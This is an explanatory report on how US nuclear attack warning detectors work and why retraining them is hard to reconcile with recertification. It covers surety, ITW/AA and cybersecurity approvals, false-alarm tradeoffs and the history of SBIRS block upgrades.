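# Retraining cadence and recertification for nuclear attack warning software

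## How nuclear attack warning works and where its software sits

Nuclear attack warning software uses satellite and radar measurements to report whether missiles are in flight, what type they probably are and where they are likely to land. In the United States it runs inside Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment (ITW/AA), the network of sensors, processors and command centres that warns of an attack on North America. The software's core is the detector, which decides whether sensor data show a missile launch and, if so, what type of missile. Russia runs a comparable network and China is building one, but nearly all public information about such software is American, and the US government keeps most test results secret.

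A detector built around older missiles may perform poorly when other states field missiles that burn faster, look dimmer or fly along unfamiliar paths. Updating it is slow because each new version must go through recertification, the tests, reviews and approvals required before it can replace the certified baseline. That baseline is the exact version of software and data that the military has approved for operational use. The military is cautious because a faulty update could raise a false alarm or miss a real attack.

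The military could handle this conflict in roughly four ways: freeze the software and change it rarely, update it continuously, update it in stages within limits agreed in advance, or use a second kind of sensor to cover whatever the old software misses. Few authors have argued this exact question in print, so anyone comparing the four positions has to piece them together from regulations, programme decisions and research. The people whose work supports a position may not agree with all of it.

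### From launch to president

An intercontinental missile launched from a silo in Siberia would take about half an hour to reach the United States. Its engines burn for the first three to five minutes, and the hot exhaust radiates strongly in the infrared. Satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) detect that heat. Some are in geostationary orbit, where they stay above one point on the equator, and others are in highly elliptical orbits that give them a long view of the far north.

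The satellites send their data through relay stations to a Mission Control Station, which processes the data from all the sensors together. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) described this arrangement in its fiscal 2019 report, along with a backup station and a mobile ground system then in development. The infrared detector is part of the Mission Control Station's processing, which turns raw measurements into a claim about a missile. According to Space Operations Command, then the Space Force's operating arm, the Colorado squadron that does this work also took on data processing from a newer ground system called FORGE in September 2025. A crew on shift checks each detection and sends it on as a warning.

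About ten to fifteen minutes after launch, the warhead climbs into view of large early-warning radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain. The same Space Force unit, Mission Delta 4, operates the infrared satellites and two types of ground radar. Radar detects radio waves reflected off an object, so whatever fools an infrared sensor, such as sunlight glinting off high cloud, will not normally fool a radar. Confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor that rely on different physical effects is called dual phenomenology. How much it protects against a detector's mistakes is disputed, and the fourth position depends on the answer.

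Satellite and radar reports go to a correlation centre run by the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian command, where more software works out whether they describe the same missiles. If the reports look threatening, officers convene an assessment conference, a secure call among the warning and command centres in which NORAD states how confident it is that North America is under attack. The president joins if the threat appears real. By then perhaps ten minutes remain for a decision, and fewer if the missile came from a submarine near the coast.

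Everyone after the detector in this chain has a chance to reject a false alarm, which is a report of an attack or launch that did not happen. But a missed detection, which is a real launch that the system reports too late or not at all, gives them nothing to examine. The radars may still find the missile, but by then a third or more of the warning time has gone.

### The satellites in orbit in late 2026

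The sensors that feed the chain are partway through a long changeover. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reported that the Space Force retired the last two Defense Support Program satellites in September 2026. The program had launched its first in 1970. That leaves SBIRS, which has six geostationary satellites and four sensors in highly elliptical orbit according to Fakti.bg's *Satellites that monitored the threat of World War III*. MeriTalk counted only two sensors in highly elliptical orbit in June 2025.

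The successor programme, Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared (Next-Gen OPIR), is late. MeriTalk reported that its first launch had slipped from the end of 2025 to March 2026 at the earliest. RTX (2026), whose Raytheon unit makes the sensor, said in April that the first satellite was complete. In October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Space Force moves six NSSL launches from Vulcan to SpaceX*, the Space Force moved one of the new warning satellites from the Vulcan rocket, which had been grounded since February, to a Falcon Heavy.

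The plan for covering the Arctic, which a missile from Russia would cross, is unsettled. The Space Force requested no money for Next-Gen OPIR's polar satellites in fiscal 2027, arguing that new constellations in low and medium orbit will cover the region, but a House committee voted to authorise $415 million for the polar satellites (ExecutiveBiz, *Space Force FY27 Budget Request for Key Orbital Capabilities*). The medium-orbit constellation has not begun launching. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in July 2025 that its first launch had slipped to spring 2027, though Collins (2026), in *BAE Systems-Made Missile Tracking Satellites for Space Force Pass Preliminary Design Review*, still gave late 2026. The Space Development Agency had 63 satellites of its current batch in low orbit in July 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *SDA Tranche 1 launch targets Oct. 10 as GPS moves off* (2026),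 but that count includes satellites that only relay data.

A new satellite changes the software's inputs even if foreign missiles stay the same. Each sensor has its own resolution, noise and viewing angle, so the same launch produces different data. Machine-learning researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it receives in use. In attack warning, either a new missile or a new satellite can cause it.

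### The detector's three jobs

A warning detector has to notice a launch, identify the type of missile and predict where it will land. A new missile can make it unreliable at one of these tasks while leaving its performance on the others mostly intact.

Detecting a launch means picking a small, moving hot spot out of a background of fires, gas flares, volcanoes and sunlit cloud. This is harder when the missile gives off less heat or burns for a shorter time. Lockheed Martin, which builds the next-generation satellites, has presented their sensors as a way to deal with dimmer, faster-burning missiles, according to Airforce Technology's *Raytheon delivers second missile-warning sensor for NGG satellite*. Software matters as much as optics. The SBIRS ground release Block 20, which entered service in August 2019, suppressed clutter better so that dimmer targets stood out, according to DOT&E.

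Analysts can identify a missile's type by comparing its brightness pattern and the speed of its climb with records of known missiles. As a rocket climbs, its brightness rises and falls in a pattern set by its engines, with a dip when one stage drops away and the next ignites. The methods the US software uses are not public. A missile with no earlier record can be misidentified even when it is bright and easy to see. This error matters because commanders use the type to judge whether the launch could threaten North America or is a short-range missile in a regional war.

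Predicting the impact area is mostly ballistics. Once the engines stop, gravity determines nearly all of the remaining path, so an ordinary warhead's position and velocity at burnout determine where it lands. On the most fuel-efficient path of 10,000 kilometres, the burnout speed is about 7.2 kilometres a second, and an error of one metre a second moves the predicted impact point by about six kilometres. Before burnout, the software also has to assume how much longer the engines will run, which it can infer only from the missile's type. If the last stage accelerates at 50 metres per second squared, one extra second of burning shifts the impact point by some 300 kilometres, so misidentifying the missile can lead the software to predict the wrong target. Glide vehicles are harder to predict because they manoeuvre in the upper atmosphere after the booster has finished, so even an accurate burnout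 measurement can't determine where they will land.

There is no public information on how well the fielded software does any of this against the newest missiles. DOT&E wrote that Block 20 performed well in a preliminary analysis but missed the required level on some measures. It added that the Air Force could not emulate some emerging threats during the test, which would limit any conclusions about them. The full results are classified.

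### The threshold

Most detectors reduce the evidence to a score and report a launch when the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases the chance of missing a real launch, and a small improvement in one can greatly worsen the other.

Suppose the sensors pick up a million harmless hot spots a year, and their scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Real launches of a familiar missile score 7 on average, with the same spread. A new, dimmer missile scores 6 on average. For a threshold *t*, the expected number of false alarms a year is a million times the chance that a harmless spot scores above *t*, and the share of missed launches is the chance that a real one scores below *t*.

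| Threshold | False alarms a year | Familiar missile missed | Dimmer missile missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 0.3 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 4.5 | 3.4 | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| 4.0 | 32 | 0.1% | 2.3% |

At a threshold of 5, the system gives a false alarm about once in three and a half years. It misses one familiar launch in 44 and almost one in six launches of the dimmer missile. Operators could bring the dimmer missile's miss rate back down to 2.3% by lowering the threshold to 4, but false alarms would become about 110 times as frequent, one every eleven or twelve days. Real systems use many successive measurements and several satellites, so their numbers would differ, but lowering the threshold would still reduce misses and increase false alarms. A large attack would also be far harder to miss than a single launch.

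The main reason to change the detector itself, and not just its threshold, is to avoid this tradeoff. If new software could separate the dim missile from the background as well as the old software separated the familiar one, the threshold could stay at 5 without more false alarms.

### Retraining, parameter changes and code changes

Engineers can change a detector in several ways, and the differences matter for approval. A code change alters the program's instructions, for example by adding a step that filters out sun glint. A parameter change alters values that the instructions use, such as the threshold or the stored brightness pattern of a known missile. Retraining is a parameter change that applies only to a learned detector, one whose decision rule was fitted to example data by machine learning. It fits that rule again on new or additional data. An optimisation procedure picks the new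 parameters, called weights, and may change all of them at once.

A toy detector with two weights illustrates the difference. It multiplies a hot spot's brightness by 2, adds the speed at which the spot brightened multiplied by 1, and reports a launch if the total is at least 10. A familiar missile with brightness 5 and brightening speed 1 scores 11, so the detector reports it. A new fast-burning missile with brightness 2 and brightening speed 4 scores 8, so the detector misses it.

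Lowering the threshold to 8 would catch the new missile, but it would also cause a false alarm when a flickering gas flare with brightness 3 and speed 3 scores 9. Even before testing, an engineer can be sure that the detector will still report every launch it reported before.

Retraining carries no such guarantee. Suppose the procedure settles on weights of 1 and 3. The new missile now scores 14, but the familiar one scores 8, below the threshold of 10, so the software misses it. Researchers call a case that the old model got right and the updated model gets wrong a negative flip. With weights of 2 and 2, both missiles score 12, but so does the gas flare, which causes a false alarm. Every version uses the same source code to multiply, add and compare the total with 10. A reviewer who compared the old and new code line by line would find no difference, because only the file of weights changed.

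Anyone can work out on paper how retraining changes a detector with two weights. Modern learned detectors can have millions, so testing is the only practical way to find out what retraining has done. A detector made of hand-written rules and stored missile patterns is easier to follow, but it also goes out of date, and somebody still has to update the patterns and get the new version approved. The conflict between keeping the software current and keeping it certified therefore predates machine learning, which mainly makes each change harder to check by reading.

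### What is public about machine learning in warning software

A Defense Innovation Unit solicitation with a deadline of 24 September 2026 is the clearest recent statement of official interest. The unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, wants AI software that fuses radar, satellite imagery, video and intelligence reports into a constantly updated account of space and missile threats. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) quotes the unit's complaint that existing tools struggle to tell closely spaced objects apart and to "keep threat models current", which is nearly the problem of the ageing detector. The unit wants results on screen within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. It also wants alerts to carry confidence scores and to feed workflows that involve an analyst, have only human supervision, or run automatically.

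This product request shows what the Pentagon wants rather than what it runs. It does not name the "existing tools", and Peck's account does not link the project to ITW/AA. The partnerships he mentions, Northrop Grumman with Camgian and BAE with Scale AI, concern missile defence.

Among contractors, the closest link between warning software and machine learning is SciTec, a subsidiary of Firefly Aerospace that works on both. SciTec developed the FORGE system and says the Space Force has used it with data from an experimental wide-field satellite launched in 2022, according to Defense Daily's *Firefly Aerospace Says Space Systems Command Using FORGE for WFOV Satellite*. Firefly Aerospace (2026) announced in May that SciTec had won an Air Force Research Laboratory contract to put deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) onto small processors for detecting and tracking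 targets. However, the contract is for research into future capabilities, and the announcement is a vendor's account of its own work. When Space Operations Command accepted the FORGE processing software in 2025, it praised the release's speed, accuracy and automation in its notice but did not mention machine learning.

No public source appears to show a learned detector whose output goes forward as a warning in the US warning chain. But the government does not publish the algorithms, thresholds or false alarm rates, so a learned component could be part of the processing without outsiders knowing. Public sources do indicate that the Pentagon is looking to buy learned tools to identify missile threats, and that at least one supplier of its warning software is building learned detectors for other purposes.

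## Which rules govern a change to warning software

A new version of the warning software may need three separate approvals, which people often call simply "certification". Nuclear surety certification covers the risk that software could help to arm or launch a nuclear weapon without an order. Operational acceptance and ITW/AA certification cover whether a warning system works well enough for commanders to rely on it. Cybersecurity authorisation covers the risk that an intruder could read, alter or disable the system.

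| Approval | Who decides | What the tests cover | What triggers a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear surety certification | The Air Force Safety Center | Whether software could wrongly send, alter or block the signals that ready, release or make safe a weapon | Any change to nuclear critical software, and sometimes changes around it |
| Operational acceptance and ITW/AA certification | The operating command accepts the system; US Strategic Command certified one in 2013 | Detection, reporting and accuracy, in tests and in a trial period | New satellites and large ground releases; the rule for smaller changes is unclear |
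| Cybersecurity authorisation | A senior official who accepts the risk for that system | Security controls and known weaknesses | Expiry of the approval, or a significant change to the system |

The surety certification rules probably do not apply to warning software. Anyone arguing for a frozen baseline would naturally cite them, because surety certification has the most detailed public rules of the three.

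### What surety certification is for

Nuclear surety is the US programme of measures that keep nuclear weapons safe, secure and under authorised control. It rests on four standards, whose current text is in the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), an instruction that took effect in December 2024. The military must have measures in place to prevent:

1. a nuclear yield from a weapon that is in an accident or that a crew jettisons;
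2. deliberate arming, launch or release, except on emergency war orders or at the direction of competent authority;
3. inadvertent arming, launch or release, in normal conditions and in credible abnormal ones;
4. unauthorised access or action, "by physical or digital means", that could lead to the loss, arming or launch of a weapon.

The words about digital means are new. Deborah Rosenblum, a senior acquisition official, said in the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* that the standards had not changed in substance since 1960. The older fourth standard, in the Department of the Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), called only for "adequate security". Each service follows its existing rules until it publishes revised ones.

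All four standards guard against accidents and against people using a weapon without an order. If warning software falsely reported an attack and the president ordered a launch in response, the launch would breach none of the standards, because the order would come from competent authority. The surety programme could therefore work as intended without preventing a nuclear war started by a false alarm.

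### Whether it covers warning software

The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) sets the detailed rules for software. The manual also applies to the Space Force until that service writes its own. It covers software that handles the data needed to target, arm, launch or release a nuclear weapon, to authorise or monitor its use, or to make it safe.

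Two of those verbs, "authorize" and "monitor", do not appear to cover warning software, although a warning helps the president decide whether to authorise a launch and a detector monitors the use of foreign missiles. The manual defines "authorize" narrowly, as entering the code that unlocks a warhead. It does not define "monitor", but its passages on monitoring concern the state of the US weapon, such as the display that shows a bomber crew whether a bomb is safe.

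The manual's central concept is the critical signal, an action or message that helps a weapon system arm, launch or release a weapon, or makes the weapon safe. Developers must trace every critical signal from "human intent", meaning the action of an authorised person, to the weapon. Warning software operates before that chain begins, by informing people who may then form an intent.

The manual does not require surety certification for software that plans an aircraft's nuclear mission, even though that software deals with targets, because an operator enters the targeting data into the weapon system and so supplies the human intent. If one operator is enough to exempt planning software, warning software should be exempt too, because a crew, an assessment conference and the president all stand between it and any weapon.

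The broader rules also do not mention warning sensors where they define nuclear weapon systems or state their scope and purpose. The Department of Defense's 2024 instruction defines a nuclear weapon system as a weapon and its means of delivery, with the associated equipment, facilities and people. *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013), the directive that this instruction replaced and the Air Force manual still cites, covered weapons and weapon systems in the department's custody. The Department of the Air Force says its own surety programme is meant to prevent the unauthorised activation of critical functions.

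The conclusion is only probable, because the Air Force Safety Center's nuclear weapons safety branch decides which of the manual's requirements apply to what, and the public rules do not show whether it has ever ruled on a warning system. The manual also covers software that interfaces with covered software, so a direct data link from a warning system into a weapon system's software would require at least some retesting. Under a broader rule that it has since replaced, the Air Force (1994) required design certification for anything that could degrade "the command, control, and status reporting capability", which someone could stretch to include warning.

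The largest gap is in nuclear command and control, the system through which the president directs nuclear forces. The 2024 instruction leaves that system's safety and security to a separate, classified directive. If the US military imposes something like surety certification on warning software, the requirement could well be in that directive.

US policy requires a human decision between a warning and a launch. According to the Department of Defense, only the president can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and the United States pledged in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing that decision. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, Congress said that the use of AI should not compromise the principle that positive human action is required to carry out the president's decision. These commitments restrict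 what a detector's output may trigger without a person, but they don't address how often engineers may change the detector.

### How surety verification works

The manual provides for three types of verification, and the Safety Center decides which one a change needs.

The most demanding requirement is Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis. It applies to nuclear critical software (software that can affect the signals that ready, release or make safe a weapon) and to anything that shares memory with it. Analysts check that the software does what it should, then look for anything it does that it should not, including sabotage planted by a developer.

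Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation covers software that, for example, carries targeting data inside an aircraft or missile, supplies navigation data or tests the weapon's parts. Analysts check that the software meets the safety requirements, but they assume that any defects are accidental, and they may reuse the developer's own test procedures.

Both types require an outside team whose members cannot belong to the same company or government organisation as the developers. The two teams may not share a manager below the head of a major command or agency. A verifier who wants to join the development team has to wait three years or the length of the last release cycle, whichever is longer. The verifiers gather their own tools and keep their tests secret, and their defect reports should not let the developers work out which procedure found the fault. At the end, the verifiers rebuild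 the software themselves and compare the result with the delivered version bit for bit.

Nuclear Safety Regression Testing is much lighter and suits changes that leave the nuclear code alone and that the Safety Center thinks are unlikely to affect it. The developers can do it with their own staff and tools. They rerun the tests that show that critical signals operate only with authorisation, that commands to make the weapon safe always get through, and that the changed software still connects properly to the nuclear critical software.

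A change can require verification even if the source code stays the same. Moving a component to a different processor, or rebuilding it with a new compiler, requires a new cross-check analysis or technical evaluation if the component would normally need one. The Safety Center can also require more verification because many small changes have accumulated around the nuclear critical software, even if each was harmless by itself. When a modified component needs a cross-check analysis, the verifiers must examine every part of the system that connects to it.

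### How a file of weights would fare

The manual is a detailed public account of what the US military expects from software whose failure could be catastrophic, though it probably does not bind warning software. If the Space Force writes its own version, it could borrow from this one. Applying the rules to a learned detector shows which of them retraining could meet.

A file of weights would count as software. The Department of the Air Force includes "external parameters, configuration files, ladder logic files, and data files" in its definition of software, so engineers could not load new weights and claim that the certified software was unchanged. The manual singles out a kind of parameter change for lighter treatment only in test equipment, where new constants that just move a test's pass limits do not need a new technical evaluation. Such a change is more like moving a detector's threshold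 than retraining the detector.

Verifiers would have trouble applying the requirement that source code, including code generated by another program, be intelligible and easy to audit. Read literally, the rule might not cover a learned detector's weights, because they are data. The source code that multiplies and adds the weights could be short and clear enough to pass easily, but an auditor could read it and still know almost nothing about what the detector would do.

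The traceability rule is harder to satisfy. Developers must trace each safety requirement down to the lowest unit of software, typically a single function. An engineer can point to the lines of a hand-written detector that detect the dip in brightness when a missile drops a stage, but in a large neural network that ability may be spread across thousands of weights that current methods cannot reliably identify.

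The search for sabotage would also be much less effective. Someone who tampered with the training examples could teach a detector to ignore launches with a particular brightness pattern without changing any code. Verifiers would have to check the training data and the people with access to it, and the manual's rules on source code cover neither.

Supporters of learned detectors could reasonably reply that the manual itself acknowledges that running software is more likely than inspecting it to reveal odd behaviour, particularly in complex systems. The manual's secrecy rules also suit machine learning. A detector can look better than it is if its developers have tuned it on the launches later used to test it, and an outside team with its own hidden test data prevents that. But the manual also requires test data that accurately represent operational use, and there may be very little for a missile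 that a foreign state has flown only a few times. DOT&E raised the same problem when it complained that testers could not emulate some emerging threats against SBIRS Block 20.

The manual's ban on software that modifies its own instructions does not cover a detector that engineers retrain in a laboratory and submit as a new release. It might not cover a detector that keeps learning in service either, because that detector would change its weights and not its instructions. But fielding such a detector would break the rule that program offices may field only certified configurations, since its weights would differ from the certified copy after the first update.

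The manual does not specify how the bit-for-bit comparison applies to the weights. If verifiers treat the weights as data, they can check that the file in the delivered software matches the one they tested. If they treat the weights as a product of the development process, like compiled code, they would have to repeat the training and get an identical file. That is difficult because training usually starts from random numbers and runs on many processors at once, so two runs on the same data tend to produce slightly different weights unless the engineers have controlled every source of variation.

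The refusal of partial releases could matter most to a team that wants small, frequent updates. The Air Force defines a partial release as one with known defects that the program office intends to fix later, so a small update is acceptable if it is complete. But the Safety Center certifies a release as a whole and will not approve one component alone, so a team that changed only the weights would have to submit the entire system again. The team would also have to settle what counts as a defect, because every detector misses some launches. If the requirement set a maximum miss rate, a detector that met it would be complete. If the new version had to report every launch the old one reported, a single negative flip could block the release.

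Some of the manual's rules assume that doing nothing is safe, which is not true of warning software. When nuclear critical software detects a fault it cannot recover from, it must stop all critical signals and return to a safe state. The Air Force generally treats a weapon's failure to launch as a reliability problem rather than a safety problem. The manual also does not treat the speed of critical signals as a safety concern, except for commands that make a weapon safe. Warning software has no equivalent safe state. If it stops reporting when the data are uncertain, it may miss an attack, and a late report leaves the president less time to decide. Applied to warning software, such rules would protect well against false alarms but do little to prevent missed detections.

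### Operational acceptance and ITW/AA certification

If surety certification does not apply, the approvals that depend on a detector's performance are operational acceptance and ITW/AA certification. The clearest public example is GEO-1, the first SBIRS geostationary satellite, launched in May 2011. DOT&E tracked its approval as part of a package that also included the ground system, two sensors in highly elliptical orbit and the older Defense Support Program satellites.

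| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 27 September to 11 October 2012 | The Air Force's operational test centre evaluates the package during a first trial period |
| December 2012 | DOT&E issues a classified report that identifies a deficiency |
| 15 April to 17 May 2013 | Air Force Space Command, then the operator, runs an additional trial period |
| 17 May 2013 | The Air Force accepts the package for operations |
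| 23 August 2013 | US Strategic Command, which commands the nuclear forces, certifies GEO-1 and its ground system for ITW/AA |

The process took almost eleven months from the first day of the evaluation, and certification came 14 weeks after the Air Force accepted the system. The Air Force decided that the system was ready for its crews to operate, and Strategic Command separately decided that the system's reports could be used in the national assessment of an attack. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency accepted GEO-1's data for technical intelligence in April 2013, before the second trial period began.

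The tests covered detection performance, which the surety rules leave out. According to DOT&E, the system detected and reported every real and simulated missile event during the test periods. GEO-1 looked at each location twice as often as the older satellites, which gave analysts more data points while a missile's engines were burning and so more confidence about its type. The testers also found that adding GEO-1 had not degraded overall performance. For a retrained detector, the equivalent check would be whether gains on new missiles had come with negative flips on old ones. The public report gives no number of launches and no false alarm rate, so outsiders cannot tell how small a loss in performance the tests could have caught.

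The system was also accepted with unresolved problems that might have prevented a surety certification. The Air Force fixed the deficiency that had kept DOT&E from judging the system suitable for operations. But of nine earlier recommendations, DOT&E found that one had been satisfactorily addressed, five were in progress, and three had advanced too little. Under the surety manual, the Safety Center may reject a release with known issues, particularly safety issues. The officials who approve warning systems appear to have more discretion to weigh a remaining fault against the benefit of a better sensor.

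The Air Force accepted the second satellite, GEO-2, in November 2013, eight months after its launch, compared with two years for GEO-1. Experience with the first satellite probably helped. These times are a poor guide to how long a software update would take, because a new satellite needs check-out and tuning in orbit and new detection software does not.

Large ground releases also need acceptance, according to Space Operations Command's 2025 notice on FORGE. DOT&E's public account does not give the criteria that Strategic Command applied in 2013 or state how large a change would require it to certify again. Since then, the Space Force has replaced Air Force Space Command, and US Space Command, re-established in 2019, has taken over space operations from Strategic Command, so a different commander may now sign the certificate. It is also unclear whether the certifying command would treat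 a release that changed only a file of weights as routine maintenance, a new release or something in between. That choice would largely determine how often anyone could retrain a detector.

### Cybersecurity authorisation

Warning software needs a separate cybersecurity approval. Under the Risk Management Framework, which the Pentagon adopted in 2014, assessors check a system's security controls, such as who can log in, how quickly staff repair known weaknesses and how the system records user activity. A senior official then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and grants an authority to operate, traditionally for up to three years. A significant change can prompt a new review before that period ends.

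The Department of Defense's chief information officer sets the cybersecurity standards for nuclear weapon systems, and the National Security Agency looks for vulnerabilities in their hardware and software. DOT&E independently assesses cybersecurity during operational tests, including tests of warning systems. After the Air Force accepted SBIRS, it was still correcting some information-security problems found in the 2012 evaluation.

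A security review provides little evidence of how well a detector works. A retrained detector could have excellent access controls and a valid digital signature and still miss a missile that its predecessor caught. A more accurate detector might also depend on a software library with a known security hole. Some programmes hold a continuous authority to operate, a standing approval that lets a team release software without a new cybersecurity decision each time. That can remove one source of delay, but the software still needs operational acceptance and ITW/AA certification.

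## The case for a frozen, rarely changed baseline

On this view, the military should approve one version of the warning software and leave it alone until enough changes have built up to justify another full round of tests. No US official seems to have argued in public that the software should never change. Los Angeles Air Force Base's *New SBIRS Block 10 Ground System achieves operational acceptance* (2016) reports that Brigadier General Guetlein, who ran the directorate responsible for the SBIRS ground system, called a new release "a living system" and promised further upgrades. The case for freezing therefore has to come from the test rules and from how the military has released warning software.

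### Evidence belongs to one version

Each SBIRS upgrade needs its own dedicated test and evaluation, according to DOT&E's fiscal 2016 review, *SBIRS High*. The Air Force's surety manual similarly calls for new checks on some recompiled code. A test result describes the version tested, and applying it to another version is an assumption. That assumption is especially shaky after retraining, because reviewers cannot limit their checks to the part that changed.

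Changing warning software can throw away evidence about its false alarm rate, because the replacement starts with no operating record. If false alarms occur at random at a steady rate, and a system runs for *T* years without one, testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*T* a year. The operational evaluation of Block 10, the SBIRS ground release that Guetlein was describing, lasted 79 days in 2016. Even with no false alarms, testers could have ruled out only rates above about 14 a year. Block 10 then served for 1,000 days before the next block replaced it, and a clean record over that period would have lowered the limit to about 1.1 a year. The actual number of false alarms in either period is secret.

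When the software changes, engineers can recover some of the lost operating experience by replaying stored sensor data through the new version. The Air Force's operational test centre did so for Block 10, and also used live events and simulated satellite data, according to DOT&E. None of those recordings contains a nuclear attack on the United States, so engineers have to use simulations, based on assumptions about the attack, to test how the software would behave in one. Supporters of a frozen baseline can argue that long experience with one version on ordinary days is the best available substitute for data from a real attack.

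This argument is weakened by the fact that the old version has never been tested in a real attack either, and its record covers only missiles that other states have already flown. A detector that catches all of 300 launches probably misses fewer than 1% of similar launches, but that result is weak evidence of how well it would detect a dimmer missile that first flies next year. Freezing the software therefore preserves evidence about false alarms, whose usual causes change slowly, much better than it preserves evidence about missed detections.

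### Verifiers and crews need a stable system

Outside verifiers need time to test a version that doesn't change. Space and Missile Systems Center's *New SBIRS ground system celebrates final development capstone* (2016) reports that Block 10 began a 14-day readiness run on 5 January 2016. Acceptance came almost eleven months later, on 2 December. If developers had issued a new version every three months, the testers' results would have been for software three releases old by the time they finished.

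A fixed version also makes it easier to find faults in how systems interact. The General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal programmes for Congress, described one in *Attack Warning* (1994). When several sensors reported the same threat, their separate messages were supposed to raise confidence that it was real. Under some circumstances, two new subsystems at NORAD's command centre could treat those messages as duplicates and discard all but one. Each subsystem might have looked fine in isolation. Testers have a better chance of tracing such a failure if they change one part at a time.

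The argument about operators has less direct evidence. DOT&E reported that the operational test centre used questionnaires, observation and interviews to evaluate training and human factors in tests of Block 20, the successor to Block 10. Testers evidently regard the crew as part of the system. A crew that has worked with one detector for years may know which gas flares tend to cause false detections and how its reports look when a satellite has a poor view. A retrained detector could make fewer mistakes but in unfamiliar places, and the crew might trust it when they should not. How long US crews take to adjust to a new release is not public.

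Frequent updates could also make command centres process data differently whenever a new version reached one centre before another. In *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985), Charles Bowsher, then head of GAO, told Congress that NORAD's computers and those at three other command centres did not process data identically, so the centres could reach different assessments from the same input. The Air Force had recognised the problem in 1980, but Bowsher said about half the differences remained five years later.

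### Frozen models in aviation

Aviation regulators have so far taken a similar approach to machine learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper covered only models that developers train before approval and then freeze. The agency built on that work in its first formal proposal on trustworthy AI, which it opened for consultation in November 2025. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap distinguished "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which continues to change.

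A model frozen in this sense can still be retrained. A manufacturer can do this on the ground but needs approval for the new weights, because they change an approved design. A warning detector could follow the same pattern, with its weights as part of the certified baseline and each retrained set as a candidate for the next baseline.

The comparison overstates the case for freezing, though. A camera system that recognises runways will face new lighting and new airports, but nobody redesigns runways to defeat it. Foreign missile designers have reasons to shorten a booster's burn, and a frozen warning detector must still detect the missiles they build.

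### Block upgrades since the 1970s

In practice, a rarely changed baseline means block upgrades. Engineers collect many changes into one package, test it as a whole, run it in a trial period and ask the operating command to accept it. They then hold that version fixed while they work on the next block. The military therefore pays the large fixed cost of testing once per block, not once per change.

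The US record covers both NORAD's computers inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, and the SBIRS ground system, which runs the infrared detector.

| System or release | Planned date | What happened | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 427M, NORAD's computer system | 1976 | In May 1981, GAO expected it to begin operating that November | 155 months from start to finish, against a typical 64 |
| Cheyenne Mountain Upgrade, the replacement for 427M | 1987 | The Air Force declared it operational in 1998 | 11 years late |
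| SBIRS Increment 1 | – | In operation from December 2001 | – |
| SBIRS Block 10 | – | The Air Force accepted it on 2 December 2016 | 15 years after Increment 1 |
| SBIRS Block 20 | Late 2018 | The Air Force accepted it on 29 August 2019 | 33 months after Block 10 |
| SBIRS Baseline Release 23-1 | – | Trial and acceptance complete by 18 April 2024 | Nearly 56 months after Block 20 |
| SBIRS mobile ground system | Late 2019 | The Space Force accepted it on 25 April 2025 | Over five years late |

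The military may have made smaller, unannounced changes between these releases. It also added sensors without merging everything into the old system. The sensors in highly elliptical orbit gained ITW/AA certification in November 2008, nearly five years before the first geostationary satellite, and the second geostationary satellite followed in December 2013, according to the Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report* (2019). Until Block 10, the highly elliptical sensors, the geostationary satellites and the older Defense Support Program satellites each had their own ground system. This separation limited how much a new satellite could disturb the existing software, but the military had to staff and maintain three systems.

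### What caused the delays

Certification accounts for a fairly small share of the longest delays. According to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), the acquisition phase of 427M took the normal 34 months, but the next phase ran 91 months over. Software conversion took 69 months instead of the typical 12, adding 57 months, and testing took 26 months instead of the typical 6, adding 20. Site preparation added the other 14. Even if approval requirements had caused all the extra testing, they would explain less than a quarter of the overrun.

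GAO blamed the delay on fragmented management and unsuitable computers. Eight contractors worked under four contract offices, only one of which was at NORAD. The Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had also ordered NORAD to use standard military command computers, which were not designed for real-time work. The auditors looked for evidence that the acquisition rules had caused the delay and found none.

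The replacement for 427M had similar troubles, and GAO's 1992 and 1994 audits traced many of them to the lack of an overall design for how its parts should fit together. The Air Force declared that three subsystems had reached initial operational capability, but its own test centre found that none of them met users' requirements. One often relayed critical warning messages too slowly and sometimes failed to relay them. US Space Command ran separate tests and passed only one of the three. Because of these results, the Air Force had to keep the old computers running beside the new ones, at an extra cost of $22 million a year, according to GAO.

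This episode is probably the best historical support for a frozen baseline. The tests delayed the replacement, but the faults they found were real, and the older system kept working in the meantime. If the replacement had not been required to pass, the Air Force might have switched off a working system and relied on one that lost messages.

Management and funding problems also explain much of the delay in the next modernisation of Cheyenne Mountain. The Air Force began the work in 2000 but did not settle the requirements until 2004. It then expected the last critical missile-warning functions in fiscal 2007, more than three years late. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) attributed the programme's problems to unstable requirements, reduced funding and weak oversight.

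SBIRS costs grew by almost 300% and the first satellite launched roughly nine years late, according to GAO. DOT&E had earlier warned that the programme's software was immature and that contractors were developing the satellites and ground system at the same time. By 2015 the new satellites were in orbit but their ground system was still in development, according to GAO testimony carried by SatNews (2015). Development took up most of the 15 years between Increment 1 and Block 10, since the final sequence of tests took less than a year.

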